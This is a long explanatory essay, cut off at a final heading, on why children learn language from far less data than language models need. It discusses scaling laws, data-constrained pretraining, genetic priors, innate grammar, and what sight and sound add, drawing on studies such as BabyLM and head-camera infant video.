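The first published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the original results from a chart, reading the loss of each run from the colour of its dot. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding had made matters worse. Their corrected fit, which leaves out five outliers, is

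L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

with the loss in natural-logarithm units of 1.44 bits each. The correction left the best-known practical advice intact, which is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that this guidance holds up when the analysis is disturbed in various ways.

### What unlimited size would save

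Larger models learn more from each token, but according to the formula, making a model larger can only make up for a lack of text up to a limit.

Training takes an amount of computing proportional to N times D. With a fixed budget, a developer has to trade size against text, and the best balance is where 1 percent more size would lower the loss exactly as much as 1 percent more text. Adding 1 percent to N removes α percent of the size term, and adding 1 percent to D removes β percent of the text term. At the best balance, then,

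A/N^α = (β/α) · B/D^β

and the two terms together come to (1 + β/α) · B/D^β. Now let the model grow without limit. The size term shrinks to nothing, so the model can reach the same loss with a smaller amount of text, D′, for which

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) · B/D^β

Solving for the ratio gives D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the original constants, β/α is 0.84, and 1.84^3.51 is 8.5. With the corrected constants, β/α is 1.05, and 2.05^2.73 is 7.1. An infinitely large model would therefore need between a seventh and a ninth of the text.

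The formula may be too simple, since it treats the effects of size and text as independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that its errors are largest when a model is very large or very small relative to its training text. Their alternative raises the sum of the two terms to a power, so that more text helps a large model more than a small one. The condition for the best balance between size and text is unchanged, and the saving follows from the same expression with different constants.

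| Constants | α | β | Saving in text from unlimited size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5-fold |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1-fold |
| Videau and colleagues, 404 runs by another team | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7-fold |
| Videau and colleagues, 134 runs of their own | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7-fold |

Patel makes this argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, where he rounds the saving to about tenfold. He puts people on a different curve because a tenfold saving hardly matters next to a gap of thousands to millions.

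The calculation is right, but it starts from a model with the best balance of size and text, and many models are far from that balance. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) describes a common practice of training on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the recommended number, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 16 trillion tokens, most of the avoidable loss comes from the model's small size. The formula implies that an unlimited model could match it with about an eightieth of the text using the original constants, or a 175th using the corrected ones. Small models of this kind therefore make the data gap look much larger than the learning method requires. Even so, 16 trillion tokens is 40,000 times what a well-read 20-year-old has heard and read, so a 175th of that text would still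 be about 230 times as much as the 20-year-old's total.

### The brain as a very large learner

Some people who think today's methods are roughly sufficient reply that the brain is such an oversized learner. It has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Patel, who raises this reply to reject it, guesses that the largest models have around 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse contributes about as much as a parameter (nobody knows whether it does), a person's brain is a far larger network than any of these models, and a person reads far less text.

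The formula gives this idea little support. With the corrected constants, a network of 100 trillion parameters trained on 200 million tokens, which is Patel's estimate for a person by adulthood, would predict text no better than a network of 55 million parameters trained on 1.4 billion tokens. The smaller network is less than half the size of the GPT-2 models in Frank's study. If the formula held for brains, a lifetime of language would leave an adult with the skills of a very weak language model.

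That result is odd enough to cast doubt on the formula as well as the reply. The imaginary brain has 500,000 parameters per token. The most oversized models that Hoffmann's team trained had only a few, and Besiroglu and colleagues had to exclude the five most extreme because their losses were far higher than the formula could fit. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, went up to 14 parameters per token. They found, as Videau and colleagues did, that additional text helps a larger model more, which also means that additional size helps less when text is scarce. No experiments have tested ratios between 14 and 500,000, but if the formula's known errors continue in the same direction, an oversized learner would do worse than the formula predicts.

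The writer Gwern's essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* starts from an effect called grokking, in which a small network first memorises a set of arithmetic problems but can't solve new ones. After much more training on the same problems, it learns a general procedure and begins to solve new ones too. Gwern suspects that ordinary language models stop at the equivalent of the first stage, because memorising works so well on huge collections of text. People, by contrast, are bad at memorising pages of text and good at general rules.

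He proposes training a network of 10 to 100 trillion parameters on a small, very varied collection of about 100 million words. Strong penalties would discourage memorising, and the training steps would cycle between large and small to push the network out of solutions that only memorise. He expects such a model to appear to be failing for most of its training. That would explain why nobody has found the effect, but it also makes the idea hard to refute, since any disappointing run might have stopped too soon.

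Nobody has tried it at anything like this size. Gwern asks at what size models stop becoming more data-efficient, and says he isn't sure anyone knows. He suggests a low-compute first test on hard arithmetic problems, where a small network trained his way should improve faster with scale than a conventional one, even if it does worse on average at first.

### Training when text is scarce

Developers had little reason to use text sparingly while they could always collect more, but that is changing. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computing used for pretraining grows fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by only 3 percent. Researchers have therefore started to ask what a developer could get from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing. That is also roughly the right question for comparing models with children.

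The simplest way to get more out of a limited amount of text is to train on it again. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), up to four passes are nearly as good as the same amount of new text, and further passes add less and less. With still more passes, ordinary models overfit, which means they keep improving on the training text but get worse on text they haven't seen.

Kim and colleagues studied how to train better models on 200 million tokens of web text, roughly the human total on Patel's estimate. They first tried the standard methods of making more passes over the text and using larger models. Both eventually made performance worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. So with standard methods, the unlimited model in the scaling-law argument wouldn't be the best one.

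The main remedy was weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step of training. Only patterns that recur in the text can then keep large weights, so one-off details are harder to memorise. Developers normally set weight decay to 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models did best at about 30 times that strength, with eight passes over the text, and that larger models then became reliably better than smaller ones. By extrapolation, they estimate that a model of unlimited size trained this way would match the standard method with 2.29 times less text. The best model they actually trained needed 2.09 times less.

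Kim and colleagues also greatly reduced the amount of text needed by training several models on the same text, each with a different random start and order of documents, and averaging their predictions. Each model seems to learn somewhat different regularities. Three models of 300 million parameters did better together than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues estimate that combining all their methods would reduce the text needed 5.17-fold if the size and number of models were unlimited. They achieved a 3.75-fold reduction with five trained models of 1.4 billion parameters each.

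A child has only one brain, so it would be strange if human efficiency depended on averaging the predictions of many learners, but a single model can keep most of the gain from averaging. Kim and colleagues had eight small models generate text, then trained one new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original data. The new model kept 83 percent of the benefit.

Later work has added smaller improvements. Xu and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and on copies of it with random words hidden. On top of strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. Their clearest improvement on a test of skill was from 45 to 55 percent on yes-or-no questions about a passage. Guessing gets about 50 percent, so the result is better evidence of how weak such small models are than of improvement. Diffusion models (the family that includes the 2025 BabyLM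 winner, Simple Diffusion) had seemed to make better use of scarce text than next-word predictors, but Xu and colleagues found that most of this advantage vanished once both kinds of model had strong weight decay.

Another approach is to have the model write more text to train on. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining (Yang et al., 2025), a program searches the training collection for pairs of documents on related subjects. A model learns to write one document in a pair from the other, then writes new documents based on the whole collection. No stronger model supplies knowledge, although the search for pairs relies on an existing tool. In runs of up to a trillion tokens, models trained on the original and new documents together gained up to 60 percent of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much real text would have brought. If scores rise by the same amount each time the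 text doubles, that gain is equivalent to about six times as much real text. Other researchers train a model on artificial patterns before it sees any language, which is closer to giving it an inheritance than to getting more from each word.

Given these results, Frank's GPT-2 models probably learned less from their 24 million words than they could have, because he trained them without weight decay. A better recipe would have lowered their loss, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest it would not have made them accelerate. They repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted the text term of the scaling law to each method. The exponent was between 0.23 and 0.24 for the standard method, for strong weight decay, and for strong weight decay with many models. The better methods needed less text by a constant factor, but each doubling of the text still removed about 15 percent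 of the avoidable loss, the same as with the standard method.

For the model with 8 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens, multiplying the fivefold saving by the 80-fold to 175-fold saving from unlimited size gives a combined saving of roughly 400-fold to 900-fold, if both savings hold so far outside the experiments and don't overlap. The adult's 40,000-fold advantage would then shrink to between about 45-fold and 100-fold, and some of that must reflect the many subjects the model has read about and the adult hasn't. The remaining gap is still considerable, but it leaves much less for an unknown human learning method to explain than Patel's thousands to millions.

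Constant factors also matter less than the exponent as text grows. With an exponent of 0.235, halving the avoidable loss takes 19 times as much text. A method that doubled the exponent would reduce that to a little over four times as much. Gwern therefore wants his arithmetic test to look for a change in the exponent and ignore the constant. Such a change would make a model's learning look more like that of the children in Frank's data.

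## What children inherit through their genes

A language model usually starts training with random weights, whereas a newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. People often object that evolution was the child's pretraining, so it makes no sense to compare a newborn's data needs with those of an untrained network.

Evolution can supply a great deal before any learning begins. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by a mother of another species still grow up to dig their own species' kind. Zador considers people an exception because they spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal.

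Evolution might help children learn language by giving them stored knowledge, as it seems to have done for animals that dig burrows. It might instead have given them a better learning procedure, so that a brain learns more from each sentence than a network does. It might also have built in goals and rewards that steer children towards useful experience. Pretraining stores knowledge in a model's weights, so comparing evolution to pretraining works best if genes also hold a lot of knowledge.

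### How much a genome can hold

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome takes about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel answers the objection with this kind of calculation. He gets 3 gigabytes because he allows a whole byte for each base pair, but the conclusion is the same. He guesses that the largest models have 5 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, such a model would fill 10 terabytes, about 13,000 times the genome's 750 megabytes.

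The genome also contains the instructions for the rest of the body. Only 1 to 2 percent of it, or 8 to 15 megabytes, codes for proteins. Other stretches control when and where cells make those proteins, so the part that matters for the brain is probably larger than the protein-coding part, but it must be well below the full 750 megabytes.

A complete list of the human brain's connections would be far too big to fit in the genome. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the list would take at least 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes, for the roughly 10 billion neurons of the cortex. Even for a mouse brain, a simple list would need about 10 terabytes, according to *Constructive connectomics*. By contrast, a tiny roundworm has 302 neurons, and its genome could hold a full list of their connections about two thousand times over.

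So a child can't have inherited anything like a copy of a trained network's weights. But genes can hold rules for growing a network that are much smaller than the network itself. To see how much smaller, Shuvaev's team gave each neuron in an artificial network a binary label. A second, much smaller network took the labels of any two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them. The researchers alternated between training the large network to recognise handwritten digits and training the small one to reproduce the resulting connections.

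About 2,000 parameters were enough to set some 600,000 connections in the large network, which then recognised 94 percent of digits with no further training. Guessing would get 10 percent, and full training gets 98. If the whole human genome achieved the same 322-fold compression, it could specify a network of about 240 gigabytes, still only a fortieth of Patel's 10 terabytes.

This arithmetic constrains compact priors much less. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that everything an adult knows about English takes about 1.5 megabytes, so the genome could hold it 500 times over. Babies learn whatever language the people around them speak, which is the reason to think English isn't encoded there. Expectations about what kinds of rules languages have might take only a few hundred bits, and they could greatly reduce the data a child needs to learn rules that ordinary speech rarely reveals, such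 as the one for the question about the crying boy.

### Learning procedures and rewards

Patel thinks evolution's contribution resembles good hyperparameters and loss functions more than trained weights. Hyperparameters are settings developers choose before training, such as the number of layers and the size of each adjustment to the weights. The loss function defines what counts as an error, and therefore what the network learns to do. Patel reports that the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone considers the loss functions the more important part of evolution's contribution.

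An inborn interest in faces shows how this might work. Zador mentions that monkeys raised without ever seeing a face prefer faces the first time they see any. Such a preference needs very little space in the genome, yet it could direct a human child's attention to the people who are talking for years. A language model, by contrast, has a single objective during pretraining, and predicting a word in a spam page normally counts as much as predicting one in a textbook. No experiment covered here measures how much data better rewards would save, so Marblestone's proposal remains a plausible idea.

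Some evidence also exists for inherited learning procedures, but it comes from animals. Young rats form a mental map of space the first time they explore outside the nest. They are born with the tendency to make maps and learn each map's content from experience. Zador suspects that the brain's language areas similarly give children a structure to fill in. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, goes further and holds that the brain runs a much better learning algorithm than today's networks do.

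Stored knowledge gives a learner a head start, while a better learning procedure makes it learn faster. Shuvaev's team compressed the weights of a network that recognises photographs of things like cats and airplanes. With the compressed weights, the network started at 76 percent correct instead of 10, but it then improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached 76 percent by training. In Frank's vocabulary data, however, children's learning speeds up. Knowledge present at birth doesn't explain that on its own, although a memory that matures on a genetic schedule might.

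If evolution accounts for the trillions of tokens in pretraining, a pretrained model should learn new skills as efficiently as an educated adult. Patel's second reply to the evolution objection is that the model still needs far more material for each skill. An adult learning another programming language doesn't need a hundred professors. Evolution can't have stored knowledge of programming languages, so if Patel is right about the models, the adult's advantage must come from a better way of learning or from what the adult has already learned.

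### Whether grammar is innate

Linguists have argued about inherited priors for much longer than AI researchers have. In 1957, Noam Chomsky compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order. He assumed that nobody had ever said either one, so a purely statistical learner would have to treat both as equally remote from English. Yet English speakers recognise at once that only the first is grammatical.

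His better-known argument, the poverty of the stimulus, is that children learn rules for which they hear almost no direct evidence. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2025) gives a typical case. A speaker who knows that the judge and the spy will visit somebody can ask "Who will the judge and the spy visit?" But if the judge will visit the spy and somebody else, no English speaker asks "Who will the judge visit the spy and?" Situations that would call for the second question are rare, yet speakers reliably learn to avoid it. Nativists conclude that children are born with a universal grammar, a set of limits on what a human language can be.

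A universal grammar should make real languages easy to learn and languages that break its limits hard. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that language models show the opposite pattern, because they need far more text than children do and learn many "impossible" languages, such as English with parts of each sentence reversed, about as easily as real ones. Other researchers have stressed that models struggle with some impossible languages. Bowers and Mitchell reply that the hardest of these put the words of each sentence in random order, which leaves no word order to learn, and that another scrambled words differently for each sentence length, which amounts to many languages at once.

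Researchers who favour statistical learning answer that language models have already refuted the strongest nativist claim. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) note that networks trained only to predict words learn to prefer "The keys to the cabinet are" to "The keys to the cabinet is" without being given the concept of a subject. As late as 2015, a review by leading nativists maintained that statistical methods could not handle some comparable contrasts without built-in formal structure. Futrell and Mahowald think a learner can consider almost any kind of rule, as long as it favours simple ones. Languages may also have adapted to their learners' biases, which would explain part of the fit between the two.

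Futrell and Mahowald concede that the poverty of the stimulus still holds as an argument about the amount of data, since networks learn grammar from much more text than children hear. But they see no evidence that innate grammar is the main thing networks lack. Researchers have tried several ways of building grammatical structure into networks, and these made learning somewhat more efficient but didn't come close to eliminating the gap. Futrell and Mahowald expect better general learning methods to do more.

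The results on impossible languages are good evidence that networks lack the limits Chomsky proposed, but weaker evidence that such limits make children learn quickly. A learner could be able to learn reversed sentences and still learn English quickly because it had a better memory, and nobody can raise a child on an impossible language to see what happens. The BabyLM results also restrict how much a universal grammar could explain, because the gap between children and models is widest for everyday knowledge, such as where a kicked ball goes, which a universal grammar doesn't contain.

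### Giving a network a prior

McCoy and Griffiths tried to build a prior into a network and measure how much training data it saved. They started with artificial languages, each a set of letter strings such as AB, ABAB and ABABAB, and made languages with simple rules more common than those with complicated ones. In each of 25,000 rounds, they trained a copy of the network on a sample from one language and then tested it. They used the copy's errors to adjust the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would learn that language better.

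The resulting network learned 56 test languages from almost as few examples as a program built to search for simple rules. An ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many.

Most of the advantage disappeared with English. McCoy and Griffiths trained both networks on 8.6 million words that parents had said to children and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. The prior reduced perplexity from 19.75 to 19.66. It helped more with less text. An earlier version of the study, McCoy and Griffiths (2023), reports a drop from 57.4 to 51.2 for a small network trained on about 270,000 words, and from 23.4 to 22.7 for the largest network trained on half the 8.6 million words. Since doubling the text from that half took the ordinary network from 23.4 to 19.75, the prior helped about as much as having an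 eighth more text.

Bowers disputes even this modest success, arguing in *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?* that the simulations don't show rapid learning of English. He would have welcomed evidence of rapid learning, because it would have supported something like a universal grammar.

*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that the network received only a good starting point, whereas a true prior keeps influencing the learner throughout training. McCoy and Griffiths had trained the network on each test language for only 6 to 15 passes. When Well's team trained it for longer, the network began to memorise its examples and got worse on new strings.

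They also tested the network on a language in which every string has some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples, the network could tell where a string should end only if the string had at most 38 As, whereas a learner that had found the rule would succeed at any length. The original test did not reveal this because it used only the 25 most frequent strings from each language.

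Goodale et al. (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, offer a different explanation of what the network gained. They found that training on a single well-chosen artificial language could help as much as training on 5,000. The network seems to acquire useful parts, such as a counter, rather than a general preference for simple rules. Evolution could also have supplied such parts, so this explanation does not weaken the idea that children inherit something similar.

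A larger experiment used patterns unrelated to language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated sequences of 12-by-12 grids in which each cell has one of ten states. For each sequence, a new small random network sets a cell's next state from the current states of the cell and its neighbours. To predict what comes next, a language model has to infer this hidden rule from the earlier grids. The researchers trained models on 164 million tokens of these patterns and then on ordinary text.

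Training first on the patterns lowered perplexity on text by up to 6 percent in the main comparisons. The models also reached an ordinary model's final score with up to 1.6 times fewer tokens, counting the patterns. Starting with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text instead of the patterns was less effective. Most of the benefit was in the attention layers, which suggests that the model had learned a way of using context. On school mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, the model's score rose only from 36.6 to 37.9 percent. The largest model had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 98 billion tokens of text, so nobody knows whether the benefit lasts with trillions of tokens.

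The program that generates the patterns is short enough to fit easily in a genome, and a brain that practised on such patterns would begin with more than its genes had stored. But reducing the text needed by an eighth, or even by a factor of 1.6, closes very little of a gap that is a factor of thousands. Researchers have tried only a few priors, so these experiments are a poor guide to the most that evolution could have contributed. They do show that a good prior for natural language is hard to find.

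### Games without familiar objects

Taking priors away from people is easier than giving them to networks. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested people on a simple game in which a robot climbs ladders to reach a princess. Forty people, given no instructions, finished it in just under a minute on average, using about 3,000 inputs. Another forty played a version with unfamiliar textures in place of the recognisable objects, and took about 2 minutes and 6,500 inputs. A program that learned by trial and error, with a built-in reward for exploring, needed about 4 million inputs for either version.

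The main experiment used a larger game with a key, a door, spikes and an enemy. The game's appearance varied between versions, and 120 new players tried each one.

| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
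| Misleading objects, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| That background, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden together | 20 | 40 |

In the hardest version of the game, players moved almost at random. Many gave up, and others said they could finish only by memorising it. Knowing what a key is for helped players, but being able to tell where the objects were and to assume that things that look alike behave alike helped them more.

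Much of people's apparent efficiency at games therefore comes from what they already know. But players still needed far fewer inputs than the program. At the input rate of the simpler game, 20 minutes is about 60,000 inputs, while the program needed 4 million for a much easier task. Players also kept their knowledge of gravity and the arrow keys. This knowledge helps too, since turning the game on its side or reversing the keys raised the time from 1.8 to about 3 minutes. The study can't separate the effect of this knowledge from that of a better learning procedure.

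Priors can also mislead. In another small game, the researchers hid rewards in empty space. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game, while a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

The experiment doesn't show that these priors are genetic. Babies expect objects to hold together and move as wholes by about two months, so genes may well be responsible for much of that. But they can't distinguish a cliff from a step they can walk down until about 18 months, which leaves plenty of time for learning. And no gene can contain the idea that keys open doors or that princesses need rescuing. People invented keys, ladders and stories about princesses, and the players had learned about them from others, so some of what looks like an inborn advantage over the program is inherited culture.

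### What a genetic explanation would mean for culture

If genes account for much of the child's efficiency, the data gap makes models look like worse learners than they are, but that doesn't mean people depend less on culture. Modern humans evolved a few hundred thousand years ago, and for nearly all of the time since, nobody could read or do calculus, however well their genes had prepared them to learn. An inborn interest in faces and voices may be useful mainly because it helps children learn from other people.

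A small genetic contribution would not help the case for culture either, because the missing information could come from the child's own senses. The share of the gap that genes explain is therefore not evidence for or against the importance of inherited culture.

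## What children learn from sight, sound and interaction

Words are a small part of what a child takes in. A toddler who hears "the ball is under the sofa" can usually see the sofa, crawl over to it and reach for the ball. Some researchers therefore object to measuring the data gap in words alone. They argue that if everything a child sees, hears and touches counts as data, the child may receive as much as a language model, or more.

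### How much data the eyes deliver

The best-known estimate of how much visual data a child receives comes from Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. The two optic nerves together have about two million fibres. If each fibre carries one byte a second, the eyes have sent the brain about 115 terabytes, compared with 90 terabytes for 30 trillion tokens of text at three bytes each. In an earlier version, LeCun assumed ten bytes a second per fibre and concluded that the child had received about fifty times as much data as the largest language models.

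Patel converts sensory input into tokens and estimates that a person receives tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood. LeCun's later figure is equivalent to about 38 trillion tokens by the age of four, roughly a hundred to a few thousand times as many. The estimates differ so much because nobody knows how many bytes of vision are worth one token of text.

The number of bytes a child receives is also a poor measure of how much the child learns. At LeCun's lower rate, a child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes, about as much as a transcript of every word a typical child hears by age three. Nearly all of that visual data repeats what the child saw a second earlier. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that an adult's knowledge of English takes up 1.5 megabytes, an amount of data the optic nerves would deliver in less than a second.

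A better measure is how much the input reduces the learner's uncertainty about something. Suppose predicting the next word takes 8 bits on average from the earlier words alone, and 7 bits if the listener can also see the room. Sight then contributes one bit per word, regardless of how much data the eyes send. Over the 20 million words a child hears by age three, that adds up to 2.5 megabytes. The one-bit figure is invented, and children also learn things from sight that nobody mentions, such as how a ball bounces. But the calculation shows how terabytes of visual input could contain only a few megabytes that help with language.

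### Learning language without sight

*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* notes that blind children learn language largely without trouble, although some studies link sight to faster learning. This suggests that children don't need those terabytes to make up for the missing words.

*The role of vision in the acquisition of words* (Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson, 2024) compared the vocabularies of 40 children blind from birth with those of several thousand sighted children. The blind children were about half a year behind on average, though individuals varied widely, and they said much the same kinds of words. At Frank's typical rate, a child hears about 3.4 million words in half a year. By this rough measure, sight reduces the number of words a toddler needs to hear by a few million, a tiny part of the gap of trillions between children and language models.

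Blind children even learn words for seeing. In *Language and Experience* (1985), Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman describe a blind girl called Kelli who understood "look" to mean exploring something with her hands. When asked to look up, blindfolded sighted children tilted their heads back, but Kelli kept her head still and reached upwards. She had worked out a sensible meaning from how people used the word and from what she could touch.

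A few deafblind people have learned language very well with much less sensory input. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned English through letters spelled into her hand, and graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904. In the 1980s, the linguist Carol Chomsky tested three deafblind adults who understood speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face. Their English was excellent, although two of them had lost both senses before age two.

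These cases are weaker evidence than they first appear. All four could see and hear for at least their first year and a half, and Keller's teacher was with her almost constantly for years. People who are deafblind from birth often acquire far less language. But many of them also have other disabilities, and few are around people who use a language they can perceive, so their difficulties don't settle the question either.

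Blind children still have hearing, touch, movement and contact with other people. A blind child can learn what a ball does by dropping it and listening to where it rolls. Sight may be unnecessary only because the other senses can provide much of the same information, in which case the evidence from blind children doesn't show that a child could learn from words alone.

Deaf children whose parents sign to them from birth learn sign language on a normal schedule. Those who have no language they can perceive in their early years often have lasting difficulty with grammar, even though they have seen as much of the world as other children. Access to other people's language therefore seems to matter much more for learning language than the amount of visual data a child receives.

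### Models that see what a baby sees

Researchers can test what sight adds by training models on recordings from a baby's point of view. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University used 61 hours of video from a head-mounted camera that a boy called Sam wore on and off between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Their model learned to give matching internal representations to a video frame and the words someone said at that moment. According to Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words*, it could pick the picture of a named object out of four about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by guessing. It also recognised many objects in new pictures.

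Sixty-one hours is only about five days of Sam's life, at twelve waking hours a day, and the model had no built-in knowledge of how words work. Its success showed that a simple method can learn some word meanings from ordinary family life. But the test covered only nouns for physical objects. The model did very well on "sand" and "car" but no better than chance on "hand" and "room", so it had not learned words in the order children do.

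Later work with much more video has been less encouraging. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) used 863 hours of head-camera video from children aged 6 to 30 months. The researchers first measured how closely the pictures matched the speech. An existing program scored how well each frame fitted the words spoken at that moment, then scored randomly shuffled pairs in the same way. The match is 0 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For the children's video, the match was 0.012.

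They then trained two kinds of model on this video and on other collections of similar size. One kind learned to match pictures with sentences and the other to write captions. In the test, a model had to choose between two options, such as which of two pictures a word described.

| Training material | Match between pictures and words | Matching model, correct | Caption model, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
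| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 67% | 62% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56% | 52% |
| Adults' head-camera video | 0.017 | 51% | 49% |
| Children's head-camera video | 0.012 | 54% | 51% |
| Guessing | | 50% | 50% |

Poor matches seem to explain most of the difference. When Lin and colleagues shuffled all the captions on the photographs, both models fell to chance. However, the matching model still scored 61 percent when they shuffled only three quarters, so it can cope with many wrong pairs if the rest are clear. In family life, clear pairs may be much rarer than one in four, since people talk about where they went yesterday and what they will have for lunch, or tell a child to stop doing something.

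The match score may underestimate what a child could learn from these scenes. The scoring program learned from pictures and captions on the web, so it may miss connections that a child notices by following a parent's gaze or remembering what happened a minute ago. The 863 hours of video also cover less than two and a half months of waking life, and infants that age do not yet understand words.

The pictures didn't improve the models' language either. The matching model's language network scored 72.4 percent on text-only tests before training on the children's pictures and speech together, and 71.4 percent afterwards. The score of the caption model's language network fell from 58.8 to 54.6 percent.

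The BabyLM Challenge had similar results with clearer pictures. For its image track, the organisers supplied 50 million words of ordinary text and 2.9 million images with 50 million words of captions. Three teams entered eight models in 2024, and none beat the organisers' own. The organisers' best image model averaged 65.2 on the text tests, compared with 64.8 for their best text-only model and 75.7 for GPT-BERT, which won the text track. The organisers suggest that models may learn to solve tasks from only one kind of input, or may fail to combine the two well. The only image entry in 2025 also fell short, according to Charpentier and colleagues.

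Learning from images can make a model's grammar worse. *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* confirms this and reports that merging the model's weights with those of a text-only model partly corrects the problem.

These failures don't show that sight is useless to children, because the models may be bad at using it. But nobody has yet shown that training a model on what a child sees, along with as many words as a child hears, brings it close to a child's language ability.

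### A model for each child

The First 1,000 Days project at Princeton has gone furthest in training models on sound alone. Raviv and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Science* in November 2026, built a separate model for each of eight infants and trained it on the speech recorded around that child at home.

Each model had two main parts. The first cut the speech into slices of 20 milliseconds and sorted them into 512 kinds of sound. The second learned to predict which sound would come next. The researchers counted a word as learned once the model had confidently predicted its sounds from what came before at least 15 times. Unlike the BabyLM models, these had to find the words in the sound.

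By the equivalent of 12 to 15 months, the models could distinguish 36 to 38 of the 39 speech sounds of English. They later learned thousands of words. On a checklist of 649 common words, each model's progress differed from its child's by an average of 22 days.

The home recordings were noisy, so the researchers trained the models on clean computer-generated readings of the transcripts, which made the task easier than a baby's. The task was also different, because a model that can predict the sounds of "cup" has not learned what a cup is, whereas the children's scores came from parents' reports of which words the child understood.

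The models needed a great deal of speech, and received up to eight hours of it a day at around 3,500 words an hour. With a tenth of this speech, a model for one girl, called Coral in the study, learned none of the checklist words by 24 months. With three tenths, it learned 80. With half, it learned only 19 percent of the full vocabulary, because many words are rare and no longer occurred often enough.

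A child would probably cope much better with half as much speech. Half of eight hours a day, at 3,500 words an hour, is 14,000 words. That is close to the average in the Swedish study of nine-month-olds, and children who hear that much learn to talk normally. Part of the model's decline may come from settings that the researchers chose for the full amount of speech. Even so, its steepness suggests that the model learns less than a child does from each hour of speech.

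Repetition mattered as much as the amount of speech. The sleep-like replay at the end of each day favoured speech from recent days. With five or fewer passes a day in total, the model learned words poorly. It needed 25 to 30 passes, and replay beyond that helped very little.

Replaying eight hours of speech 24 more times would take 192 hours at normal speed, so a brain that did this overnight would have to replay it many times faster. The total of 25 to 30 passes is also well above BabyLM's limit of ten. The Princeton result shows that replay can help a network learn much more from a limited amount of speech, but not that children replay speech on anything like this scale.

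### Why the vocabulary curves match

The researchers built much of the acceleration in these child-like curves into their models. They increased the models' speech input from two hours a day in the early months to eight at 14 months. They also started the part that learns words with a very low learning rate, so each example changed its weights only slightly, and then raised the rate along an S-shaped curve. The results therefore conflict less than they seem to with Frank's finding that word learning accelerates in children but not in language models.

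The researchers also fitted the timing to each child. They set the middle of the learning-rate curve at the age when the child knew about half the checklist words. They based how often the model updated its weights on the age at which the child understood 50 words, and chose the amount of replay that best matched the child's progress. Because of this fitting, the models of children who learned early would be expected to learn early too, as they did.

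Counting words by a threshold also makes the curves steeper. A model's ability to predict a word can improve gradually, but the word is added to the list all at once when it passes 15 correct predictions. Frank instead tracked the gradual change in probability, so his result and the Princeton result can both be right. To find out whether this kind of model accelerates by itself, researchers would have to train it with a constant learning rate and a constant number of hours.

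If real children have something like a rising learning rate, it could come from the maturing brain. In *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*, Frank, Marchman and colleagues (2026) combined many studies and found that children keep getting better at recognising words until at least age five. This improvement was closely linked to early vocabulary, but a larger vocabulary may make recognition faster, so the link doesn't show which causes the other.

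### Choosing what to learn next

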